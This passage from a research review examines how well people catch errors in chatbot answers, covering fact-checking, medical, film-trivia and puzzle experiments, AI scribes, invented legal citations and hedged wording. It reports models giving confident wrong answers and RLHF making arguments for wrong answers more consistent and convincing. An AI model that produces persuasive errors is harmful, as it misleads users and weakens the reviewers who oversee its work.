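| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People judged claims less accurately with a wrong explanation than with no help. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, so people could have improved on their own 74% accuracy by accepting every verdict. They accepted 87% of the right verdicts and rejected 35% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.61. Steyvers and colleagues found almost the same AUC with different questions and mostly different models.

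Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia paragraphs, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

When people who had only the explanation rejected a wrong one, their most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim said that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and that his body was taken to New York for burial. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to support the claim.

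Si and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 argue both for and against each claim. This helped people when its single verdict would have been wrong, but hurt them when it would have been right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The argument for the claim repeated that ranking, and the argument against it gave the correct one, fifth. A reader who didn't follow baseball had no way to choose between them, because both were stated with equal confidence. Overall, the paired arguments helped people no more than the Wikipedia paragraphs alone.

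### How much does expertise help?

Most of these participants were members of the public judging questions outside their field. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues) compared 30 people with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine to 30 with no such background. These 60 people judged a sample of 500 answers to health questions, and several language models judged answers from the same collection. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, with instructions to make about three quarters of them wrong in a particular way.

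The table gives the average of the share of sound answers accepted and the share of flawed answers rejected, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Type of question | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on health articles | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Sent in by the public | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| About medication | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Experts did better than laypeople on every type of question. On questions based on health articles, the published accuracy figures imply that both groups accepted about 90% of the sound answers, but experts caught nearly 80% of the flawed ones and laypeople about 60%. The experts also consulted references, such as the website of Britain's National Health Service, so their advantage did not come only from memory.

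Their advantage nearly vanished on the questions the public sent in, which were much longer and often included personal circumstances. One person who worked at an airport asked when it would be safe to return after shingles. Judging an answer to such a question requires both knowing the facts and working out what the person needs.

The labels may also explain some of the low scores. The study uses a broad definition of hallucination that includes answers that don't address the question. In one example, someone asked what damage hydrogen peroxide drops would do to a broken eardrum, and the answer warned only that hydrogen peroxide can be harmful. That answer is useless but not false, and a sensible reader might not call it a hallucination. Agarwal and colleagues report that medical experts agreed almost perfectly with the labels, which is hard to reconcile with experts' 59% accuracy on the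 public's questions.

GPT-4 did no better than laypeople overall, but this is weak evidence about current models. Its scores improved when the researchers gave it the experts' reasons for their judgments.

### Do stronger models make errors harder to catch?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that questions people found easy also tended to be easy for the models. But for larger models with more post-training, there was no range of easy questions where either the models made no errors or people could reliably spot them. A supervisor who limits such a model to easy questions therefore still can't rely on people to catch its mistakes.

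Early models often avoided answering questions. Larger, more heavily trained models much more often gave sensible-looking wrong answers, including on difficult questions where human supervisors frequently overlooked the error.

In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, co-author Wout Schellaert concludes that user supervision "is not the solution" because people rely too much on models and can't recognize their errors. That is too sweeping, since search results and medical training both helped people detect errors in the other experiments. The researchers also collected dozens of examples of similar unreliability in newer models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't measure how well people notice the models' mistakes.

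The two experiments led by Nahar allow a rough comparison over time. In both, participants given no warning or search results rated correct answers 3.98 on average. The average rating for answers with minor errors rose from 3.29 when GPT-3.5 wrote them to 3.66 when GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 did, and the average for answers with major errors rose from 2.56 to 3.01. This fits the claim that errors are becoming harder to spot, but the newer models may not be the cause, because the researchers also changed the instructions for producing the errors and made a new selection of questions.

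In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers evaluated answers from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Le Chat in three rounds, which covered real events, then everyday problems, then questions designed to mislead the chatbots. The evaluators tended to reward long answers and many references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't exist. When Le Chat planned a trip to Japan for mid-May, it suggested cherry blossom festivals that would already be over. The evaluators rarely reported flaws of this kind.

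One question was about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators objected. They also disagreed with one another, giving one answer about a travel schedule the lowest, middle and highest possible scores for relevance.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The examples make this plausible, but the study can't isolate the cause because the researchers changed both the questions and the scoring form between rounds. The study had only three evaluators, all members of the research team. It is more useful for showing how informed people can overlook errors than for estimating how often they do.

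### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways that can make the same reader look careful or careless.

| Study | Who judged | Where the errors came from | Looking things up | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Public | Models' own mistakes | Forbidden for trivia | 37–50% |
| Nahar and colleagues (2024) | Public | Written on request | No sources supplied | 67% |
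| Nahar and colleagues (2025) | Public | Written on request | Search results for two of three groups | 67% |
| Si and colleagues | Public | Model's own mistakes | Wikipedia paragraphs for some groups | 22% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Health graduates and laypeople | Written on request | Experts used references | About 74% |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Three researchers | Models' own mistakes, some provoked by trick questions | Some checking of sources | Not measured |

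Plain accuracy depends heavily on the share of wrong answers. With GPT-3.5's explanations, people accepted 87% of right answers and rejected 35% of wrong ones. A reader with those rates would judge only 48% of answers correctly if three quarters of them were wrong, but 82% if one in ten were wrong, with no change in her ability. In the medical study, someone who called every answer flawed would have been right about 74% of the time, which is higher than the laypeople's accuracy on all three types of question. The AUC avoids this problem because it weighs right and wrong answers equally.

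Experiments in which most answers are wrong also give a poor idea of what it's like to check a model that is usually right. On the revised AA-Omniscience test, only about 7% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were wrong. Suppose the same reader checks 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. She rejects three or four of the wrong ones and about 12 of the 90 right ones, so most of her rejections are mistaken and she misses six or seven errors. She may also become less watchful because she so seldom finds a real error.

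Errors written on request can be easier to catch than natural ones, as with a brilliant neon green, but a subtle fabrication may be harder. An invented error can also concern something most people know, whereas models tend to make their own mistakes about obscure facts, which readers are unlikely to know either. In results from Si and colleagues, people without any help judged 61% of the claims correctly when GPT-3.5 was right about them, but only 49% when it was wrong. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that readers know less about the claims the model gets wrong.

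A test that forbids people to look things up shows how well they can judge an answer from its text alone, but understates how well they could do with a search engine. A test that puts search results beside every answer probably overstates how well people do in everyday use, because chatbot users first have to decide that an answer is worth checking. The participants also knew they were supposed to judge the answers, which probably made them more alert than ordinary users.

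### When people do catch errors

People are best at telling correct answers from wrong ones when they can quickly compare an answer with something they know or have just seen. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had just seen the picture being described, and they caught 86% to 91% of the errors. Health graduates caught nearly 80% of the flawed answers to questions based on health articles. The Radboud participants, who had passed a quiz on the subject, also seem to have rated false answers lower.

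People can still accept wrong answers when they have the source, if checking against it takes work. In a study by Wen and colleagues, readers had three minutes to check an argument against a story, and they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers even before the model was trained with RLHF.

Readers with no source to check can still catch an answer that contradicts itself, as in the example about the burial of Charles Evans Hughes. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, however, RLHF made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent, so this cue may be disappearing.

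Readers' own knowledge can also mislead them. When people who had only GPT-3.5's explanations rejected a correct one, they were relying on personal knowledge or a guess 46% of the time. In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly labeled as false the claim that Alcatraz had a music room where prisoners could earn playing time through good behavior, but a participant who had once toured the prison believed she remembered that it was true.

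## What do people do with a wrong answer once they have it?

A reader who can't tell whether an answer is right can look for another source, accept the answer, rely on her own judgement or decide that she doesn't know enough to say. Her choice depends on more than how likely she thinks the answer is to be true. In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, for example, a warning helped people detect false answers but didn't make people less willing to share them. In 2026, three research groups published experiments that recorded both what people did with AI answers and whether they got the questions right.

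### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their answers and could always decline to give one. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

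The model's answers gave no hint of this. According to one, Monica in *Like a Cat on a Highway* drives a 2007 Fiat 500 that reflects her practical and resourceful nature. According to another, she drives an Alfa Romeo and Monica Bellucci plays her. In fact, she drives a Toyota Aygo and Paola Cortellesi plays her.

In Study 1a, 36% of responses were "don't know" without AI, compared with 6% when people could consult the model. The model failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b used recorded answers. In that study, "don't know" responses fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

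Studies 2 to 4 added incentives for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Studies 3 and 4, they saw a reminder of this at every question. Study 4 also displayed the AI answer automatically.

| | No AI | No AI, money at stake | AI | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, "don't know" | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
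| Study 2, correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3, "don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3, correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4, "don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4, correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

People in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

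People used the model to fill gaps in their knowledge, but some must also have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for the model's wrong one. In the same comparison, wrong answers rose from 55% to 89% of responses. About 16 of those 34 percentage points came from a fall in "don't know" responses, and the other 18 came from a fall in correct answers.

Participants may also have copied many of their remaining correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues describe all the recorded answers as incorrect, but two of the 18 would earn credit under their own marking scheme. One is that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, and the other is that the team in *Beckham* wears white shirts. Someone who copied every answer could therefore have scored about 11%, and participants with AI scored between 7% and 11% when no money was at stake.

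People relied on the model somewhat less when money was at stake. In Study 3, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake. In all three studies, people with AI also got more answers right with money at stake than they did without it, and in Studies 3 and 4 they said "I don't know" slightly more often. But they still got far fewer answers right than people without AI, and money hardly affected their confidence, which averaged 74 in Study 2.

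Based on the averages in Study 3, a participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions and a participant without it about 3 cents, while someone who answered "I don't know" to all six would have lost nothing.

The "don't know" figures also include blank responses and random typing, but not hesitant guesses such as "green?", which counted as answers. Some people without AI may not have bothered to answer, whereas people with AI could easily copy from the screen. But laziness can't explain why confidence more than doubled, or why the difference remained when wrong answers cost money.

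These experiments compare having an answer with having none, so they can't show that confident wording caused the change. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. They also consider that people may trust AI, or that having any answer available may make it feel easier to commit. If the last explanation is right, the words "Fiat 500" alone would have had the same effect.

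### Following advice that is right half the time

In the film experiments, participants often had no way to work out the answer themselves. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that anyone can solve with a little thought but that tempt people into a particular mistake. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

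In their first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, always with a short explanation. People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Those rates correspond to an AUC of 0.56, slightly lower than the AUCs in the studies of how well people judge AI answers.

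Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with strategically using a tool such as a calculator while still thinking for oneself.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People without a chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which people didn't open the chat. If the whole drop from 46% to 32% came from the 53% of puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and they would otherwise have done as well as the group without one, then wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those cases. In most of the other cases, people would have answered wrongly without it.

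Shaw and Nave count every answer that matches the chatbot's wrong advice as surrender, but some people may have thought about the puzzle and fallen for the same tempting answer themselves. The chatbot also presented every wrong answer confidently, so the experiment can't show whether a hesitant chatbot would have misled fewer people.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the result. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate overall, but they followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

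In a third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and accepted right advice slightly more often. Their AUC was about 0.67, compared with 0.54. Their payment and feedback came together, so the effects can't be separated. Feedback may have mattered more, since it could show people that the chatbot was often wrong, which participants in the film experiments never learned.

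Even so, payment and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong advice, measured against working alone. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot. Without payment or feedback, people got 42% of these right, compared with 31% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. With payment and feedback, the figures were 64% and 46%. Since people also did better without the chatbot, some of the extra rejections probably came from working harder on the puzzles rather than becoming more suspicious of the chatbot.

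### Who checks?

Neither of those groups of researchers measured whether people looked for a second source. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

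Most people checked either every answer or none. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. When asked afterwards, however, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. The chatbot always linked to its sources, but only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited were ones it had linked to.

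People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. They reported their trust after the task, though, so some may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes. People who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong.

Half of the participants got a warm version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth had no clear effect on how often people checked. It roughly doubled the odds that they would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, but didn't significantly reduce their accuracy. Each question had three wrong options, so warmth could have led people to choose the chatbot's wrong answer instead of another wrong one.

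Warmth may make people agree more with a chatbot in general, whether its answers are right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that warmth significantly increased agreement only with wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one in a friendlier tone, so the study did not test the effect of confidence.

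People who consulted more AI sources, such as other chatbots or the AI summaries in search results, were more accurate, but people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest checking answers with other AI tools. Their analysis gives little support for this, because the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. People who use several AI tools may just be better at such questions.

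People who consulted other AI sources were also more accurate than those who didn't only when the first chatbot was right. A second AI tool may have reassured people about a correct answer, but the study gives no good evidence that it helped them catch a wrong one.

Yazan and colleagues think web search failed to help because people had already seen the chatbot's answer and accepted the first page that agreed with it. The choice of questions may have contributed as much. They looked for questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. Recent statistics point to Colombia, but a Wikipedia page listed Venezuela higher, so someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could easily find support for it. Search did help in the 2025 experiment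 by Nahar and colleagues, where most sets of results contained the correct answer.

The participants may not be typical either, since most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the browser extension.

Regularly checking things with AI may also weaken people's own judgement. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (2026) describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percentage points. Even so, about a quarter of them felt they were improving. MIT News mentions no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so boredom or harder items could explain part of the decline.

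### Is it a mistake to follow the chatbot?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "don't know" responses can't be sensible delegation, because the model was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could know at the time, and the participants got no feedback and never saw the model's name. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same six questions in July 2026, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but often answered the others correctly. Someone used to models like these could reasonably have expected good answers.

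The participants' choices also fit their beliefs. People who had AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74, well above the 50% at which answering pays under these rules. By their own estimate they were usually right to answer, so their mistake was overconfidence rather than the decision to answer.

Shaw and Nave say that deferring to AI isn't inherently irrational, and their results support this. Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who could use it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those without it. If people used a better or worse chatbot in the same way, access would help whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. But people's confidence rose from 65% to 77%, a larger increase than in their accuracy.

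Some of this deference is harder to excuse. Anyone can check a puzzle like the bat and ball in a few seconds by adding up the prices, without knowing how reliable the chatbot is. People in the film experiments relied on the model less when money was at stake, so some of them probably had doubts they didn't bother to act on when it wasn't.

Following a chatbot that is usually right can be a good policy overall but fail badly on particular subjects. The film experiments drew all their questions from such a subject, so they show how badly the policy can fail but not how often people run into the problem. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that "don't know" responses might not fall as far when the advice is usually correct. But they might fall just as far if people have learned that a chatbot is reliable, and a user can't tell from its wording when she has moved to a subject it handles badly.

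### Would a person have the same effect?

None of these experiments included a human adviser who gave the same answers in equally fluent prose. Marcoccia and colleagues find the deference striking because people in earlier research typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's. But someone who has never seen the film has no initial view to move from. The weight-guessing experiments by Sah and colleagues showed that confident advisers presented as human can also sway people with wrong answers.

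An experiment could separate the possible causes by giving everyone the same wrong answer about Monica's car. One group would see only "Fiat 500", another a hedged version, and a third a confident explanation. Half of each group would believe the answer came from a chatbot, and the other half would believe it came from a person who had seen the film.

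## What happens to professional review when surface quality stops tracking correctness?

Unlike ordinary users, who can choose whether to check an answer, professional reviewers such as journal editors, supervising doctors and senior lawyers have a duty to check. But they seldom have time to check everything. A lawyer with an hour to review a 30-page brief can't read every case it cites, so she checks the places where the author seems to have struggled and skims the rest. A clumsy paragraph may mean that the author didn't understand his own point. A case cited without a page number may be one he never opened. If he gives two dates for the same contract, at least one is wrong.

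Rough sentences can alert a reviewer to unchecked facts because an author who runs out of time or knowledge tends to leave both. When a language model writes or polishes a brief, the sentences come out smooth whether or not anyone has checked the facts.

### What a lost cue costs

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 items, of which 50 are wrong, and has time to check 200 fully. The writing is rough in 60% of the wrong items and 10% of the right ones, which makes 30 wrong and 95 right. She checks those 125 first and finds the 30 errors. The other 875 items include 20 wrong ones, so if she uses her remaining 75 checks on them at random, she can expect to find about two more, for a total of about 32 of the 50 errors.

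Suppose a language model rewrites every item so that none looks rough, but leaves the errors in place. The reviewer then has to choose at random all 200 items she checks, and she finds about 10 errors.

| | Rough writing marks errors | Everything reads smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 200 checks | 32 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 18 | 40 |
| Chance that a smooth item is wrong | 2.3% | 5% |

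To find 32 errors without the cue, she would have to check more than 600 items, three times as many as she has time for.

The last row shows a second loss. Smooth items used to be wrong 2.3% of the time (20 out of 875) and are now wrong 5% of the time, but a reviewer who doesn't know this will still find smoothness reassuring. If she is used to checking only items that look rough, she will now check none, expect about 23 errors in the batch and let all 50 through.

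AI could make up for the lost cue by preventing errors. In this example, a reviewer who makes 200 random checks misses four fifths of the errors, so the reviewer is no worse off if the batch contains 23 errors or fewer, which means the model would have to prevent more than half of the original 50.

### Writing as a sign of merit

Evidence from science suggests that one such cue has already changed. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 2.1 million preprints, papers researchers post online, usually before peer review. They used software to identify abstracts with word choices typical of GPT-3.5, and measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. For preprints posted since the start of 2023, they then checked whether a journal or conference had published them by June 2024.

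More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The researchers found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, and when they counted promotional language instead of long words and sentences.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. But they measured merit by the decisions of editors and referees, who were less favorable to the complex AI-assisted papers, so the prose didn't mislead them on average. Some referees may have disliked prose that sounded like a chatbot. The software used to detect AI text also misses authors who edit it heavily, and the data can't show that using AI caused the reversal.

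The change is a bigger problem for an editor who has to decide quickly which papers deserve a close reading. If she knew which ones were AI-assisted, she could reverse her old rule for them and be more suspicious of polished writing. She usually doesn't know, and in a mixed pile the two patterns partly cancel out, so polish is a weaker guide to correctness.

She may also have more papers to read. Researchers who began using AI posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, than similar researchers who hadn't. If the batch in the example grew from 1,000 items to 1,500 with the same error rate, 200 random checks would still find 10 errors but miss 65 instead of 40. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may fall back on an author's reputation or university. That would hurt many of the people AI helps most, since the largest gains in output were among researchers with Asian names,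 many of whom probably write English as a second language.

Job applications provide a clearer test, because employers later find out whether the person they hired could do the work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal, much like a cover letter. A language model scored how well each proposal fitted the job, including whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal.

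Before ChatGPT, raising this score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value a tailored proposal, because it took effort to write and applicants who made that effort were more likely to complete the job.

In the later period, when the site offered its own AI writing tool, the score no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job. Among proposals written with that tool, higher scores were associated with less effort. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63.

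Employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, so they seem to have noticed the change. They had largely avoided false reassurance, but they had still lost a way to tell good applicants from bad ones. Reviewers in other fields may take longer to adjust, because their mistakes can be harder to discover. An editor who rejects a good paper may never learn that she made a mistake, whereas an employer soon sees whether a website works.

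Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation was based on data from before ChatGPT, so these figures don't measure what has happened since. Ratings and other visible information would probably be a poor substitute for proposals, because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability in the model.

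### Details missing from clinical notes

A missing detail is harder for a reviewer to catch than a false statement, because nothing in a well-written note shows that it is missing. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that turn the audio of a consultation into a clinical note. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* (Talwalkar et al., 2026) describes the Yale study that Axios reported. In May 2025, all 104 first-year medical students examined a practice patient and wrote a note, and an AI scribe produced another from the recording. Forty-seven students volunteered to read the AI note and then revise their own. Senior students graded both versions without knowing which was which.

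Of the 47 students, 37 found the AI note more concise than their own, and 26 said it left out important details. The grading scheme required the duration of the symptoms in the opening section, the "chief complaint". Only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave it there, though others may have given it further down. After the students revised their notes, the number of notes with a fully acceptable chief complaint fell from 21 to 16, and the number with an unacceptable one rose from 3 to 7.

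Scores for the other nine sections hardly changed, and the one decline may be due to chance. It was right at the usual 5% threshold for significance, and ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result like that about 40% of the time even if the AI notes had no effect.

The students were well placed to notice omissions because they had examined the patient and written their own note first. In a clinic, the doctor usually starts from the AI draft. Talwalkar and colleagues didn't ask whether the AI notes seemed authoritative, so their study can't show that polished writing hid the gaps.

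In another study, reviewers did see problems. The study had 30 raters score notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standardized cases (HealthDay, 2026). UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes scored lower, especially for thoroughness, organization and usefulness. Poor organization is visible on the page, so these notes may still have given readers some warning.

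Careful review also takes time. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews says the time doctors save on writing notes now goes into reviewing them. Some workers skip the review instead. Axios describes a March 2026 paper in which service workers left AI text unchecked mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

### Invented cases in court filings

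A legal citation gives the names of the parties and usually a volume and page number. These details used to be good evidence that somebody had found the case, because few lawyers would make them up. A language model can produce false ones as easily as any other text.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

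The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider the problem major.

Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the latest total leaves 944 for earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then. He may find more from recent quarters. The database also leaves out errors that courts missed or didn't discuss.

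One lawyer in New York relied on AI to review his work as well. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in his brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. The judge did not object to AI as a research aid, but entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $40,000 in fees and costs.

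Errors can also get past people whose job is to judge arguments. Charlotin lists an April 2026 case in which a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities.

### Checks that don't depend on prose

Anyone can catch an invented case by looking it up, however well the brief reads. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free lookup tool, and developers can use a version that checks every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million. This check may flag a real case that is missing from the collection, but a reviewer can search further to resolve that.

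Looking up a cited case shows only whether it exists. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts Can Standardize a Response* reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A reviewer can find many false quotations by searching the text of the decision, but has to read the decision to tell whether a brief misrepresents it. Because misrepresentations are harder to catch than invented cases, their true share may be higher than 26%.

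Fixing the detectable part of an error can make the rest harder to find. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotes but left the false statements of law in the brief. A search for quoted passages would no longer find those statements.

Hicks describes some errors that are even harder to catch. AI-written briefs sometimes rely on decisions that another court has set aside. A reviewer can find these with a citator, a service that tracks whether a case is still good law. The briefs also sometimes concede a point the client didn't need to give up, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

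Even so, a partial check can be very useful if it covers every item. Suppose an automatic lookup caught 53% of the 50 errors in the earlier example, or about 26, without using any of the reviewer's time. Her 200 random checks would find about five of the remaining 24, for a total of about 31, almost as many as she found when rough writing marked the errors. About 2.4% of the items that passed the lookup would still be wrong, so passing would be about as reassuring as smooth prose used to be.

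The check has to be independent of the writing, though. Asking a chatbot whether a case is real may produce another confident wrong answer. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer are safer but still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

Programmers can check AI-written code with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its results with the right ones. The tidiness of the code doesn't affect the outcome, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but get 2100 wrong. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may leave out 2100 or include it with the wrong answer. Tests also won't show that the customer wanted a different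 program unless whoever wrote them knew what the customer wanted.

People can also struggle to choose tests that expose errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

Mathematicians can use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It rejects any proof with a gap, however elegant, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" has a valid proof, because there are no even primes greater than 2. A person still has to check the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

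## Does it help when a model puts its doubt into words?

Case lookups and proof assistants catch errors however well the text reads, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check. Another remedy is to put an error cue back into the text by having the model write "I'm not sure" when it is likely to be wrong. This works only if the model hedges on the answers that are likely to be wrong and readers respond to the hedge.

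### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the same three models explain their answers at different lengths, in words that sounded sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]". Each participant rated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right.

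As intended, readers had the least confidence in answers that sounded unsure and the most in answers that sounded sure, for all three models. Some may have been reacting to more than the hedge, though, because one short "not sure" explanation about the colliding carts ended by endorsing a different option.

Readers were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in the bare sentence. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations of about a hundred words and 0.57 with the bare nine-word sentence.

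These scores are close to chance partly because the researchers gave every answer each wording about equally often, whatever the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they reanalyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept the "not sure" ratings when the model's probability was 65% or less, the "somewhat sure" ratings between 65% and 75%, and the "sure" ratings above 75%.

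| Model | Readers' AUC, usual wording | Readers' AUC, matched wording | Calibration error, usual wording | Calibration error, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

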